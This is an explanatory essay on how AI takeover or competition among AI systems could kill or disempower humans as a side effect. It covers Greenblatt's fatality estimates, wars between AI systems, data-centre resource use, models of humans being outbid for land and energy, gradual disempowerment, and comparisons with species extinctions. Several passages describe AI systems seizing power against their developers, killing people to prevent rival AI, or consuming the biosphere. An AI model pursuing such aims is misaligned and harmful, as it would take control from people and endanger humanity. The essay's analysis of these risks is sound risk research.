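In Critch and Tsimerman's story about solar panels on farmland, people die of hunger. Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, describes more extreme ways people might die if an AI system were far more capable than them and completely indifferent to them. The system could use the energy in living things to do whatever it was doing a little faster, or it might surround the Sun with solar collectors, which would freeze the Earth. Soares also says the system might kill people on purpose because they might build a rival AI.

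Soares says from memory that burning the living things on a square metre of land yields about ten times as much energy as sunlight delivers to that area in a day. That is roughly right. Living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, and burning all of it would release about as much energy as the sunlight that reaches the land in eight days. A system that can already build solar panels on a huge scale would gain little from this, and only once. It would more plausibly clear forests and fields to make room for panels than to burn what grows there.

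The AI researcher Paul Christiano made a similar point in a reply to Soares's post. He considered pollution from rapid industrial growth a more likely and more important danger than collectors around the Sun. He argued that machines that developed as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat and kill many people as a side effect.

Greenblatt (2025) estimates these dangers in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* and calls the notes "pretty low-effort". The estimates assume that AI systems acting against their developers' intentions have seized effectively all power. In that case, Greenblatt gives a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. The expansion could kill people by boiling the oceans or consuming the biosphere for energy and materials. People could also die in the takeover itself, or because killing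 them was one of the systems' goals. Across all causes, Greenblatt expects about half of all people to die and puts the chance of extinction at about 25%.

Expansion therefore accounts for more than half of the extinction risk that Greenblatt estimates. All these figures are conditional on a takeover. If a takeover had a 10% chance, the chance of a takeover followed by extinction through industrial expansion would be 1.5%. Side effects of competition can also disempower humans without any system seizing power, a case that Greenblatt's figures do not cover.

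Soares and Greenblatt agree that people would die if AI systems had all the power and no reason to keep anyone alive, but they disagree about whether the systems would have such a reason. Greenblatt thinks they probably would, since sparing people would take very few resources and even slight concern for them might be enough. Soares thinks that making an AI care even a tiny bit about people is almost as hard as fully aligning it with human values. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the online material for Soares's later book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, says the most likely outcome is that AI consumes the Earth for resources and wipes out humanity in the process.

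Soares and Greenblatt also differ on how much competition there would be. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because one AI system could quickly gain a decisive advantage. Greenblatt lists an industrial race among the situations where slight concern for people might not save them. If rival systems could not coordinate, and protecting people took a substantial share of any one system's resources, each might decline to do it. A few systems that wanted to expand fast could also start expanding on their own unless the others restrained them. Greenblatt's 15% may therefore be too low for a multipolar world without agreements. But no single system in such a world holds all the power, and people might keep some of it.

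Expansion could also ruin the Earth without ending humanity. Greenblatt points out that AI systems with a slight concern for people might still boil the oceans and keep the survivors in shelters, where they would be completely disempowered.

In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin doubts that many people would die passively in this way. He argues that people facing boiling oceans would fight, and the AI systems would either lose or exterminate them to remove the threat. He therefore gives only an 8% chance that AI kills between 1% and 99% of humanity, with a 63% chance that it kills less than 1% and a 29% chance that it kills everyone or leaves a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions. Unlike Greenblatt's figures, these include the chance that no takeover happens.

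The objection is strong against sudden, visible destruction but weaker against harm that builds up over decades, because people have put up with a great deal of gradual damage to their climate and soil. In Critch's stories, people also depend on the automated companies for food and other basic needs by the time they want to stop them. If Levin is right, expansion would cause a war, and most of the deaths would be deliberate killings in that war rather than direct effects of the expansion.

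### Damage from conflict between AI systems

A war between AI systems could harm people faster than industrial growth would. Christiano thinks such conflict is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. If one system grew a few days faster, this would barely change how much all the systems obtained in the long run, but it could decide which system got the larger share. A system at war would therefore have a strong reason to ignore pollution and take whatever people had that helped it win.

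Competition among AI systems could harm humans as a side effect, as human wars have harmed wild animals. During Mozambique's civil war (1977–1992), soldiers shot animals in Gorongosa National Park for meat and for ivory to pay for weapons. The park lost more than 90% of its large mammals, and the soldiers would probably have killed far fewer in peacetime.

AI systems at war would have a particular reason to attack power grids, because cutting off electricity could disable a rival's computers. Homes, hospitals and water pumps often depend on the same grid. In February 2021, a winter storm left more than four million homes in Texas without power, and the state attributed 246 deaths to the storm. Most homes had power again within days. An attack that destroyed many large transformers, which can take years to replace, could leave cities without running water or refrigeration for much longer.

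There are early signs of this danger, although people are still behind the attacks. The IEA reports that attackers have targeted data centres in conflict zones, and warns that AI could make cyberattacks easier and more powerful. It also expects data centres to have 15–27 gigawatts of their own gas-fired power by 2030, mostly in the United States. If data centres no longer need the public grid, an attacker has less reason to attack it. But their owners also lose a reason to protect it, and an attacker with its own power supply would not lose power in a blackout it caused.

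In one war story by Critch and Tsimerman, governments hand the defence of their borders to fleets of tens of millions of AI-controlled drones. To look tough in negotiations, leaders program the drones to attack automatically if a rival crosses certain lines. One automatic response triggers another, and leaders who try to stop the process look weak to their own citizens. The drones keep fighting as the people they defend die out, and the war eventually kills almost everyone.

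Critch and Tsimerman classify this as intentional killing, because the states meant to kill some people, though not everyone. A war in which machines aimed only at other machines would be closer to the bystander pattern. It would probably kill fewer people directly, but it could still kill an enormous number by destroying the grids, ports and fertilizer plants that feed billions. It would be less likely to kill everyone, since some communities grow their own food and use little electricity.

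### The present footprint of AI

Data centres' electricity use grew by 17% in 2025, and by 50% in centres built mainly for AI. The IEA expects the total to grow from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030, or from 1.5% to about 3% of world electricity. *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use* (2026), a United Nations University report, estimates slightly lower use in 2025, at 448 TWh, according to Envirotec's *UN report warns AI boom could intensify pressure on water* (2026). The table gives the UN report's water and land figures, as reported by Zawya in *AI to double data centre power and water consumption by 2030* (2026) and, for water in 2025, by the Canadian radio station CJWW.

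| | 2025 | 2030 (projected) | World total for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 485 TWh | 950 TWh | About 3% of world electricity in 2030 |
| Water | 4.5 trillion litres | 9.3 trillion litres | About 0.2% of present freshwater withdrawals in 2030 |
| Land | 6,900 km² | 14,500 km² | About 0.03% of present cropland and pasture in 2030 |

The water figures include only the water used to generate electricity, so the total is higher once cooling is added. The 2030 projection equals the basic household water needs of the 1.3 billion people in Sub-Saharan Africa, according to the UN information office UNRIC in *UN Scientists*. That is about 20 litres per person per day, far less than people need once farming is included.

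Estimates of emissions differ more. According to Zawya, the UN report projects 399 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2030, while the IEA expects around 350 million tonnes in 2035, about 2% of emissions from the world's electricity sector. Either figure would be about 1% of the world's current carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels.

AI also accounts for only part of these totals. Data centres used electricity, water and land for video, banking and storage before the recent boom, as an expert told the Australian Science Media Centre in *AI to chew through land, water and power by 2030, UN warns*. The UN report projects that AI will use about 40% of data centres' electricity in 2030.

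The side effects of using AI may eventually matter more than what data centres consume. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, assess harms that arise mainly from building AI into farming, industry and other systems. They describe how concentrated power, weak regulation, commercial pressure and secrecy allow these harms to grow. One mechanism is the rebound effect, in which greater efficiency makes something cheaper and people then use more of it, which cancels some or all of the savings. For example, if AI makes oil cheaper to find, people may burn more of it. Another is path dependence, in which a society builds so much around a technology that changing course becomes very difficult.

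The IEA's figures are consistent with a strong rebound. The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year, yet total consumption keeps rising. This is partly because people now use AI for video and for long tasks that can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer.

Schön and colleagues recommend independent checks of environmental claims, and assessments of wider harms before companies release models or build major infrastructure. Their evidence is more useful for identifying possible harms than for measuring them, and they acknowledge that the size of the harms is uncertain. They reviewed the literature without a systematic protocol and interviewed six experts, two for each of three case studies, to illustrate their framework.

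The indirect effects could also be beneficial. The IEA estimates that faster economic growth from AI could raise world energy demand by 1–4% in 2035, but well-documented uses of AI could save about 3% if industries and households adopted them widely. Each of these effects would probably be larger than the data centres' own electricity use in 2030, which would equal about half a percent of the energy the world uses today.

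None of these harms is close to threatening human survival. Today's data centres add about 0.0001 watts of heat per square metre of the Earth, and would have to use about 37,000 times as much energy to add 4 watts per square metre. Land would become a problem sooner. The UN report's projection implies that data centres' land footprint will grow by about 16% a year. If that growth continued, the footprint would equal a tenth of the world's present farmland in about 44 years and all of it in about 60. This extrapolation is not a forecast, and people would have decades to stop the growth.

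Data centres already put considerable strain on some places. The IEA expects them to account for almost half of the growth in US electricity demand to 2030, which could raise electricity prices where supply is tight. It also reports that communities are opposing new projects and planning systems are struggling with the number of applications. Local opposition can still delay or stop a data centre because companies need permits, grid connections and customers.

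## Being outbid for resources and losing control

People can also lose land, energy and food without pollution or violence, if other buyers pay more. Each sale may be lawful and please both buyer and seller, but it harms other people by raising the price. Economists call this a pecuniary externality, a side effect that reaches others through prices alone.

### A bidding example

Take a resource in fixed supply, such as land, and suppose that buyers divide it in proportion to what they spend. Humans spend 95 units of money a year and AI systems spend 5, so humans start with 95% of the supply. They need 5% to live. If AI spending doubles every year and human spending stays flat, the human share after *t* years is

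95/(95 + 5 × 2<sup>*t*</sup>).

| Year | AI spending | Human share of the resource | Cost of the 5% that humans need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 95% | 5 |
| 2 | 20 | 83% | 6 |
| 4 | 80 | 54% | 9 |
| 6 | 320 | 23% | 21 |
| 8 | 1,280 | 7% | 69 |
| 8.5 | 1,810 | 5% | 95 |
| 10 | 5,120 | 2% | 261 |

Humans start to get less than they need after about eight and a half years, when AI systems spend 19 times as much as humans do. The shortage develops quickly, since after six years humans still get more than four times what they need.

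Changing the other numbers moves the date only a little. If humans needed 1% of the supply instead of 5%, they would have nearly eleven years. If their spending grew by 3% a year, they would have just under nine. The growth rate of AI spending matters far more. If it were 20% a year, the same fall would take 32 years.

The outcome also depends on who owns the AI systems. Suppose people own them and take a share *s* of AI spending for their own use each year. If *A* is AI spending, the human share of the resource is (95 + *sA*)/(95 + *A*), which never falls below *s*. Taking 5% would therefore keep humanity permanently above its need, as long as the money reached everyone. But if half of humanity owns no part of any AI system, and starts with half of human spending and half of the need, that half still falls short after eight and a half years. Ownership also doesn't help people whose companies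 reinvest all their income to keep up with rivals.

Growth in supply helps only if it is very fast. If the supply grew by 3% a year while the amount humans needed stayed the same, humans would gain about five months. At 50% a year, they would have about 21 years before running short. If the supply doubled every year, as fast as AI spending, they would never run short. Their share would still shrink towards zero, but the supply would grow so much that they would end up with 20 times as much as they started with. Chip production could conceivably grow quickly for a while, but the area of farmland can't.

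A guaranteed share would protect humans whatever the growth rates are. If the law reserved 5% of the supply for humans and let everyone bid for the rest, humans would always have as much as they need, and AI systems would give up very little. But by year 15 the reserve would sell for about 90 times everything humans spend in a year, so its owners would be under great pressure to sell it, and others would have a strong motive to get the law changed.

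The example has a large gap because it ignores the sellers, who receive the money that AI systems spend. If people own the land, a rising price makes them richer, and they can refuse to sell the part they live on. Humanity as a whole can't be outbid for land that it owns and wants to keep, although tenants and people whose parents sold their land can be. By keeping human spending flat, the example describes a world where people have already sold most of what AI systems want, or never owned it.

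Rising prices have left people unable to buy food before. At least two million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943, and the economist Amartya Sen argued that the rice supply that year was not exceptionally low. In Sen's account, wartime spending raised incomes in Calcutta and pushed up the price of rice, and rural labourers whose wages lagged behind could no longer buy enough. The city's buyers were not trying to starve anyone. Higher prices may have been only part of the cause, since some historians think the harvest was much worse than Sen believed, and the colonial government was slow to send relief.

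### The return of Malthus

In 1798 Thomas Malthus argued that a population grows until it has barely enough food to survive. This was broadly true for most of history. But over the last two centuries, production in many countries has grown faster than population, partly because people chose to have fewer children. The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argue that AI could bring Malthusian conditions back, with machines as the growing population.

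The argument assumes that machines can do any job a person can, so employers don't care which they hire. If the number of machine workers rises while the stock of buildings and equipment stays the same, wages fall, and the owners of capital gain exactly what existing workers lose. But people and machines can build more capital, and if it grows as fast as the workforce, wages recover. Human workers' share of total income then shrinks towards zero, but each of them can buy as much as before.

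Land changes this result because nobody can build more of it. A standard formula for output makes the effect visible:

*Y* = *K*<sup>*a*</sup>*L*<sup>0.9−*a*</sup>*T*<sup>0.1</sup>.

Here *K* is capital, *L* is all labour (human and machine together) and *T* is land, whose owners receive a tenth of all income. If capital and labour both grow a hundredfold while land stays fixed, wages fall by 37% and land rents rise 63-fold. A day's wage then rents one hundredth as much land as before. General improvements in technology would not change that fraction, because they raise wages and rents by the same proportion. To make up for the lost land, people would need technology that gets more food or housing out of each hectare.

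Korinek and Stiglitz treat humans and AI systems as two populations that need scarce inputs to survive and multiply. Each new human takes about as much food and housing as ever, while each new AI system takes less and less energy and silicon. At first this looks like ordinary prosperity, since AI systems are productive and mostly need materials that people care little about. As they multiply, they bid up the price of land and energy. The human population might then shrink without anyone starving, because many couples would decide they couldn't afford children at those prices.

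This follows only if people cannot or do not assert ownership of the AI systems. Even then, Korinek and Stiglitz suggest, people could keep enough scarce land and energy to live on if the law stopped them from selling it, since they start out owning much of both. Without such a ban, they might be tempted to sell, because AI systems might earn more from the land than people could and might also be more patient. The ban would create a kind of human reservation inside an AI economy, which would last only as long as the AI systems respected property rights.

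Later work has described more precisely when wages would fall. In a 2024 model by Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to the accumulation of capital. Wages may rise forever if some tasks always remain too complex for machines. If machines can eventually do everything, wages collapse, possibly before machines take over the last task. A fixed supply of a resource such as land makes the fall worse. Matthew Barnett, then at the research organisation Epoch AI, argued in 2025 that wages could drop below what a worker needs to survive, because AI workers could multiply faster than the other things production requires.

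In Pascual Restrepo's less bleak 2025 model, human wages settle at the value of the computing power that would do the same work, so they stay above zero even though labour's share of income goes to zero. Korinek and Stiglitz also mention a force that works against their own conclusion. When land becomes the most expensive input, inventors have the most to gain from saving land, so technology might come to use less of the resource people are running out of.

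These models disagree mainly about wages, and wages matter less to people who have other income. The Malthusian argument is strongest for someone who owns neither land nor shares and lives in a country that doesn't support people without work. For it to apply to humanity as a whole, people would also have to lose or sell their property and fail to use their governments to get any of the gains back.

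### Memory chips and phones

Demand for AI is already raising the price of phones. The market research firm IDC (2025) described how the main makers of memory chips moved production from chips for phones and laptops to more profitable ones for AI data centres. *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises IDC's forecast of December 2026. AI orders and long-term supply agreements now take about half of the world's capacity for memory and storage chips. IDC expects the average phone to cost 28.7% more in 2026 and another 16.5% more in 2027, reaching $682, about 50% above the 2025 price.

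The poorest buyers lose most. Manufacturers shipped 533 million phones costing less than $200 in 2025, and IDC expects about 180 million in 2027, according to GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026). These phones would fall from about 42% of the market to 19%. Their smaller share accounts for part of the rise in the average price, since the average would go up even if no model became more expensive. Gangwar reports that IDC expects Android shipments to fall by 15.8% in 2027 and iPhone shipments by only 2.8%. Phone makers' total revenue would rise slightly.

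In February 2026, IDC (2026) forecast that phone shipments would grow by 1.9% in 2027, but it now forecasts a fall of 12.6% and expects relief only in the second half of 2028. TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026) mentions a slight rebound in shipments in 2028.

Buyers who are outbid in a shortage are shut out only temporarily if higher prices lead to enough new supply for everyone. They stay shut out if supply cannot grow or if the same high bidders take the new supply. Chipmakers can build more factories, though this takes years, and IDC also named smaller Chinese suppliers as a possible source of relief. But there are some signs that high bidders will take the new supply of memory, since IDC expects new capacity to serve AI and other servers first. *IDC Says Global Memory Shortage Could Tank PC and Smartphone Sales* quotes a warning from an earlier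 IDC analysis about a "potentially permanent" shift in the use of the world's silicon wafers. Popal and Jeronimo (2026), two IDC analysts, said that phones under $100, a market of 171 million devices, would become "permanently uneconomical".

Even so, this is much less serious than losing something people need to survive. People can keep an old phone longer or buy a used one. The loss is more serious where a cheap phone is a family's only means of banking or getting online, and Popal and Jeronimo expected the steepest fall in shipments, 20.6%, in the Middle East and Africa.

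### Electricity bills

Electricity is closer to a basic need, and the evidence on it is mixed. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) found that data centres lowered average US household electricity prices between 2015 and 2024. Each 10% increase in a state's data-centre capacity reduced household prices by about 0.4%, or about 6% in total for the average customer from 2019 to 2024. Much of the price of electricity pays for wires and power stations that cost the same however much electricity is used. A large new customer shares that cost, and may also prompt utilities to build new plants that are cheaper than the old ones.

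Companies may build data centres in states where power is getting cheaper anyway, which would make the centres' effect on prices look better than it is. To get around this, Watten and colleagues used the length of the interstate highways planned for each state in 1947, which helps predict where data centres went. They assume that, after accounting for population and the size of the economy, the highway plan is connected to electricity prices only through data centres. That is debatable because highways also attracted factories and warehouses. The link between highways and data centres is also fairly weak statistically. Two of the three researchers work at the Electric Power Research Institute, which gets much of its funding from utilities. Watten and colleagues caution that future limits on supply could reverse the effect.

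Two other working papers find small increases in household power prices. Vishrut Rana, Christian Kaps and Serguei Netessine studied 385 data centres and 42 utilities. They estimate that centres added between 2020 and 2025 raised household prices by 0.17 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $1.70 a month for a home that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month, according to Nordqvist's *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices* (2026). That is about 4% of the rise in household prices over the period. An MIT paper estimates that data centres raised household prices by 2.1%, according to EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026).

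The costs of supplying data centres with electricity are shared unevenly. Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University examined four large US grids and estimated that the growth of data centres required $8.25 billion of grid infrastructure in 2025. Data centres paid 38% of this and residents paid most of the rest, according to Bot Mutiny's *Cornell Study* (2026). CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* (2026) reports that poorer rural households bore a disproportionate share. Feng and You also estimate that data centres raised wholesale electricity prices by nearly 17% around Dallas and Fort Worth.

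Larger increases may follow. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) modelled 371 data-centre projects announced in Texas, which would need 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. In one representative case, household costs rose by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour, about 9% of the average US household price in July 2026. About two-thirds of the increase came from higher wholesale prices and the rest from new transmission lines. Letting companies build gas-fired plants near the data centres reduced the increase to 0.92 cents.

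These findings conflict less than they seem to. New demand can lower prices while a grid has spare capacity or can expand quickly, but raises them once neither is true. The wholesale and household figures also differ because utilities usually charge households a regulated price based largely on average costs. Utilities also have a duty to serve households, so they can't simply sell that supply to a higher bidder. Memory makers have no such duty. AI demand has taken cheap phones off the market, but has so far changed the typical household's electricity price by a few percent, up or down.

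### Whose demand it is

In all of these cases the bidders are companies owned by people. They buy chips and power because they expect other people to pay for AI services, and if customers or investors lose interest, the companies stop buying. The phone buyers in poorer countries are losing out to people who use AI or own shares in AI companies, many of them in richer countries. Tenants and labourers in earlier centuries lost out to other people in a similar way.

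Demand in the bidding example is different because it grows whether or not any human wants what the AI systems produce. That would require an economy of AI-run companies that earn their money mainly from one another, as in Critch's production web, and no such economy exists. The figures for chips and electricity therefore show that AI's growth can push up prices faster than supply responds, but not that the growth would continue without human customers.

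The distinction matters less to the people who are priced out. Human-owned companies could also price out much of humanity if their owners spent the profits on more machines, and the law would treat the sales the same way. But as long as people own the companies, there is somebody to tax, sue or vote against.

### Why institutions serve people

Poverty would not by itself leave humanity without control of its future, because poor people have often won political rights. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how people could become poor and lose control together. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to function. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has always been true.

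Wages make up about 60% of US output, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Companies produce what people want because people have money, and most people have money because companies need their work. If AI did the work, workers would no longer receive most of the income, and companies would have less reason to produce for them. Wages might rise before they collapsed, as in Korinek and Suh's model, so rising wages would not show that workers' incomes were secure.

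States need people to pay taxes, fight, run offices and obey most laws without being forced to. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that this need pushed rulers to share power. The same need gave rulers a reason to educate their citizens. Even a dictator depends on soldiers and police who might refuse to fire on a crowd. If a government could get its revenue from AI companies and use AI to police its streets and run its offices, it would lose much of its reason to listen to its citizens. Voting might continue, but politicians would rely on AI systems to draft laws and explain what those laws mean.

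Culture has had a similar limit, because a belief or custom that ruined the people who held it tended to die out with them. AI systems could keep spreading it after those people were gone.

These changes could reinforce each other. People who lost their wages might ask the state for an income, which would leave them reliant on a government that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden from the economy to the state. AI companies could meanwhile use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion. All of this could happen without any AI system seeking power or disobeying its instructions.

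The closest existing comparison is the rentier state, a country whose government lives on income such as oil revenue instead of its citizens' taxes. Several such governments, especially around the Persian Gulf, provide generous benefits and allow little political freedom. But Norway, which was already a democracy when it found its large oil reserves, remains one of the world's most democratic countries. Political scientists disagree about the general pattern. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to go with less democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods and in 2011 reported no sign that oil had made them more authoritarian.

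Pensioners are another difficulty for the theory, because they do little paid work, yet governments in many democracies spend heavily on them because they vote in large numbers. This suggests that formal rights can protect people whose work nobody needs. Pensioners are weaker evidence for what would happen if nobody needed the work of a whole population, since they have working children and the state that pays them still relies on human officials and taxpayers. The dependence that Kulveit and colleagues describe has never disappeared entirely, so we can't tell from history how much formal rights would protect people without it.

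### What losing resources adds

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than they are today while their share of wealth and influence shrinks. This becomes absolute disempowerment when they lose resources and struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy, because AI systems have outbid them for land, energy and raw materials or because nobody maintains the supply chains that feed them.

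The bidding example suggests a rough order of events. Suppose a government taxes all spending at the same rate. After six years, 77% of its revenue comes from AI systems, although humans still have far more than they need. By the time humans run short, the figure is 95%. People would lose most of their importance as taxpayers well before they went hungry, and the years in between would be their best chance to act. They might feel no urgency then, because they would still be living well.

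Scarcity would then make it harder to recover lost influence. People who spend everything on food and rent cannot hold out through a long strike or pay lawyers and campaigners. Those who have sold their land cannot threaten to withhold it. Sen observed that no functioning democracy with a free press had suffered a major famine, because its leaders have to face voters and critics. If he is right, political power protects people's access to food, and people who lost that power would lose the protection just as food became expensive. But his observation also implies that voters who kept their power could force a government to act even when prices were high.

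Lawful purchase also makes the loss hard to reverse. To take back land that AI companies had bought and built on, a government would have to compensate them at the new price or seize the land from companies that by then provided most of its tax revenue.

### How powerful the AI systems would have to be

Bales's *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* distinguishes three forms of disempowerment. Domination means AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation means people can no longer build good lives for themselves, for instance because they can't get food and shelter. Disenfranchisement means humanity loses its influence over the course of civilisation. Relative disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, is close to disenfranchisement, and absolute disempowerment adds incapacitation.

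Bales points out that AI systems can gain power without anyone losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer gains power in the sense of being able to do more, and so do the patients. People lose out if AI systems control them or take limited resources from them. The paper's discussion of control applies only to systems in a narrow range of ability, strong enough to overpower people but weak enough to benefit from their labour or be threatened by their resistance. Systems outside that range might still take resources, such as land, from people who are neither useful nor dangerous to them.

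Bales thinks the most radical outcomes require extremely powerful AI systems, with vast goals that no amount of resources could satisfy and the ability to obtain nearly everything. A system with a modest goal would need only modest resources and leave plenty for people. Bales considers the existing arguments for expecting such extreme systems speculative and is sceptical of AI takeover, but accepts that human disempowerment would be fairly likely if those systems existed.

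This is a strong objection to stories about one insatiable machine. Its implications for competition are less clear, because Bales sets aside the case of many systems with modest goals whose actions add up. The paper compares them to locusts, which can strip a region of its plants although each insect eats very little. No system in the bidding example needs an enormous goal. Total demand grows because the number of buyers increases or because rivalry keeps each of them spending.

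This argument still requires AI systems to have great power, but collectively rather than individually. In the example, AI systems must spend 18 times as much as everyone spends at the start before humans as a whole get less than they need. If the example described the entire world economy, the AI economy would have to be 18 times the size of today's world economy and serve purposes other than human ones, and governments that could tax it or restrict its purchases would have to do neither. Bales's judgment that the extreme claims are speculative applies to these assumptions too.

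Milder outcomes require much less AI spending. Someone who has the same needs as the average person but starts with a tenth of the spending can no longer afford them after little more than four years, when AI systems spend only as much as humans do. By then, AI systems would supply half of the tax revenue in the earlier example. A large minority of people could therefore be going hungry, and governments could be starting to answer to someone other than their citizens, while the average person still had ten times the minimum needed to live.

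## Which species survive, and what that suggests about humans

Some species survive losing land or food to a dominant species. By the middle of the twentieth century, people had eliminated wolves from nearly all of the United States outside Alaska. Ranchers and government hunters also killed coyotes in huge numbers, yet coyotes spread from the western plains to the Atlantic coast. Coyotes are smaller than wolves, breed younger and eat almost anything. Biologists use differences like these to predict which species will die out, and the same differences give a rough idea of how humans would fare as bystanders to competition among AI systems.

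### Traits that raise the risk

*Can Macroevolution Inform Contemporary Extinction Risk?* (Weil, Lavergne and colleagues, 2025) reviews what makes species vulnerable to extinction. The species most at risk generally have small ranges and populations, narrow diets or habitats, large bodies, and little ability to adapt or move elsewhere. A single storm can kill most of a small population, and inbreeding weakens the survivors. Flightless birds died out disproportionately often as people spread across the world.

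A small geographic range is one of the most reliable warning signs of extinction. *Geography of current and future global mammal extinction risk* found low risk among mammals with ranges above about 7.7 million square kilometres, roughly the area of Australia. Risk rose rapidly below that, especially under about 1 million. *Anthropocene Imperilment of Ancient Diversity and Evolutionary Potential in Terrestrial Vertebrates* estimated that risk among land vertebrates was highest for species with ranges smaller than about 22,000 square kilometres, the size of Belize.

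Island species usually have small ranges, and many evolved without predators and lost their defences. *Global patterns and drivers of extinction risk in island endemic terrestrial vertebrates* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 7,569 vertebrate species found only on islands with about 24,300 others. Since 1500, 3.12% of the island species have died out, against 0.30% of the rest. Amphibians were the exception, with no significant difference between the two groups. Range size and the number of habitats a species uses were the best predictors of risk. The result for range could have been circular, because the Red List counts some species as threatened partly for having small ranges, but it held when those species were excluded.

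Mammals heavier than about 8.6 kg, a little more than a fox, face a higher risk of extinction. Large animals tend to mature late, live at low densities and need a lot of space, according to *Identifying species traits that predict vulnerability to climate change*, so extra deaths caused by humans affect them more. Slow breeding by itself is a less reliable sign of risk. It was linked to the loss of land mammals in the last Ice Age, but Weil and colleagues found no general pattern across studies.

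The type of threat may explain some of the inconsistency. In 2000 the biologists Ian Owens and Peter Bennett reported that birds threatened by hunting or introduced predators tended to be large and slow to breed, while birds threatened by habitat loss tended to be small and specialised. Fast breeding helps a species replace animals that hunters kill, but doesn't help much if the animals have nowhere to live. The side-effects model is mostly about losing land and other resources, so people's ability to live in many places probably matters more than their body size.

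Rats, pigeons and cockroaches thrive beside people because they breed quickly and live on what people store, spill or throw away. As other species disappear, animals that tolerate disturbed land should make up a larger share of those that remain. *Anthropocene Imperilment* projects this shift for lizards and snakes and, to a lesser extent, for mammals. Humans would find it harder to live this way around machines. Rats can live on people's leftovers because they eat much the same food, but chip factories and solar farms produce no waste that people can eat.

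### How humans compare

| Trait | Species at higher risk | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Small, especially under 1 million km² | Most of the 135 million km² of land outside Antarctica |
| Population | Small | About 8.3 billion |
| Diet and habitat | Specialised | Very varied, though wheat, rice and maize supply more than 40% of calories |
| Ability to move | Poor | Excellent |
| Body weight | Above about 8.6 kg for mammals | About 60 kg for an adult |
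| Breeding | Slow, though the evidence is mixed | Slow; births rarely add more than 4% a year to a national population |
| Island life | Confined to islands | Spread over continents and islands |

Humans are widespread and numerous, like species that survive, but they are also large and slow to breed, like species that are often in danger. At best they multiply about as fast as the vaquita. But there are so many of them that a gradual decline would take a long time. If deaths exceeded births by 5% of the population every year, humanity would take about 176 years to fall from 8.3 billion people to 1 million.

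A wide geographic range protects a species mainly because most threats are local. A new predator in one region leaves the animals elsewhere unharmed. If machines changed the temperature or the air everywhere, humans would be more like an island species with nowhere else to go. Machines that took land one region at a time would be less dangerous to humanity as a whole, since people could move away or survive in the places least useful to the machines.

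People's adaptability also depends heavily on farming. Before farming, hunting and gathering supported perhaps 5–10 million people worldwide. If humanity lost all its farmland, whatever wild land remained might support a similar number, or a smaller one because there are now far fewer large animals to hunt. The species would still exist, but more than 99.8% of people would have died.

Previous exposure to a dangerous species seems to help too. *Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity* points out that Africa, where large animals evolved alongside humans, lost far fewer of them than other continents did. Humans have never lived with a more capable competitor, and AI systems are improving over years instead of hundreds of thousands of years. In that respect, people are more like the large animals outside Africa. But people can read about a danger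 and respond within a few years, whereas animal populations adapt mainly over generations.

### Survival without control

The last known aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle, died in a Polish forest in 1627. Cattle now number about 1.5 billion, but farmers decide where they live, when they breed and when they die.

Zoo animals can be powerless even when their keepers want the best for them. As the brown tree snake wiped out forest birds on Guam, conservationists caught the last 29 Guam kingfishers in the 1980s. For more than thirty years the whole species lived in captivity, where keepers chose the birds' mates and decided how many chicks to raise. In 2024 conservationists released nine kingfishers on Palmyra Atoll, thousands of kilometres away, because Guam still has the snakes.

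Cattle and the kingfisher have both survived, but neither controls its future, so a low extinction rate doesn't show that species have kept control of theirs. Humans might live much more comfortably than cattle and still be disempowered. They might also not survive, because cattle survived by being useful and the kingfisher because people cared about it, and a bystander that nobody needs or values has neither protection.

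### An estimate from past extinctions

Freitas-Groff tried to quantify the comparison in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023). The method uses reference classes, which are sets of past events that the arrival of superhuman AI might resemble. It takes the share of those events that ended badly as a starting estimate, then adjusts for whatever makes AI different. Freitas-Groff used several classes, including earlier inventions, product defects and other proposed threats to human survival, such as asteroids. The appearance of a much more capable species was the class with the most weight.

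The table gives some of the figures from that class, before any adjustment for time.

| Comparison | Share of species or genera lost |
|---|---|
| Genera of large animals, soon after humans arrived | 67% |
| Species of large animals, soon after humans arrived | 50% |
| Medium and large mammals, soon after humans arrived | 34% |
| All mammals, projected for the next 100 years | 16% |
| Species of large animals, averaged over the eight great apes | 6.3% |
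| Added risk to a bird species from each introduced mammal predator | 0.58% |
| Species of large animals, averaged over 450 primates | 0.11% |
| Added risk to a bird species from each introduced plant-eating mammal | 0% |

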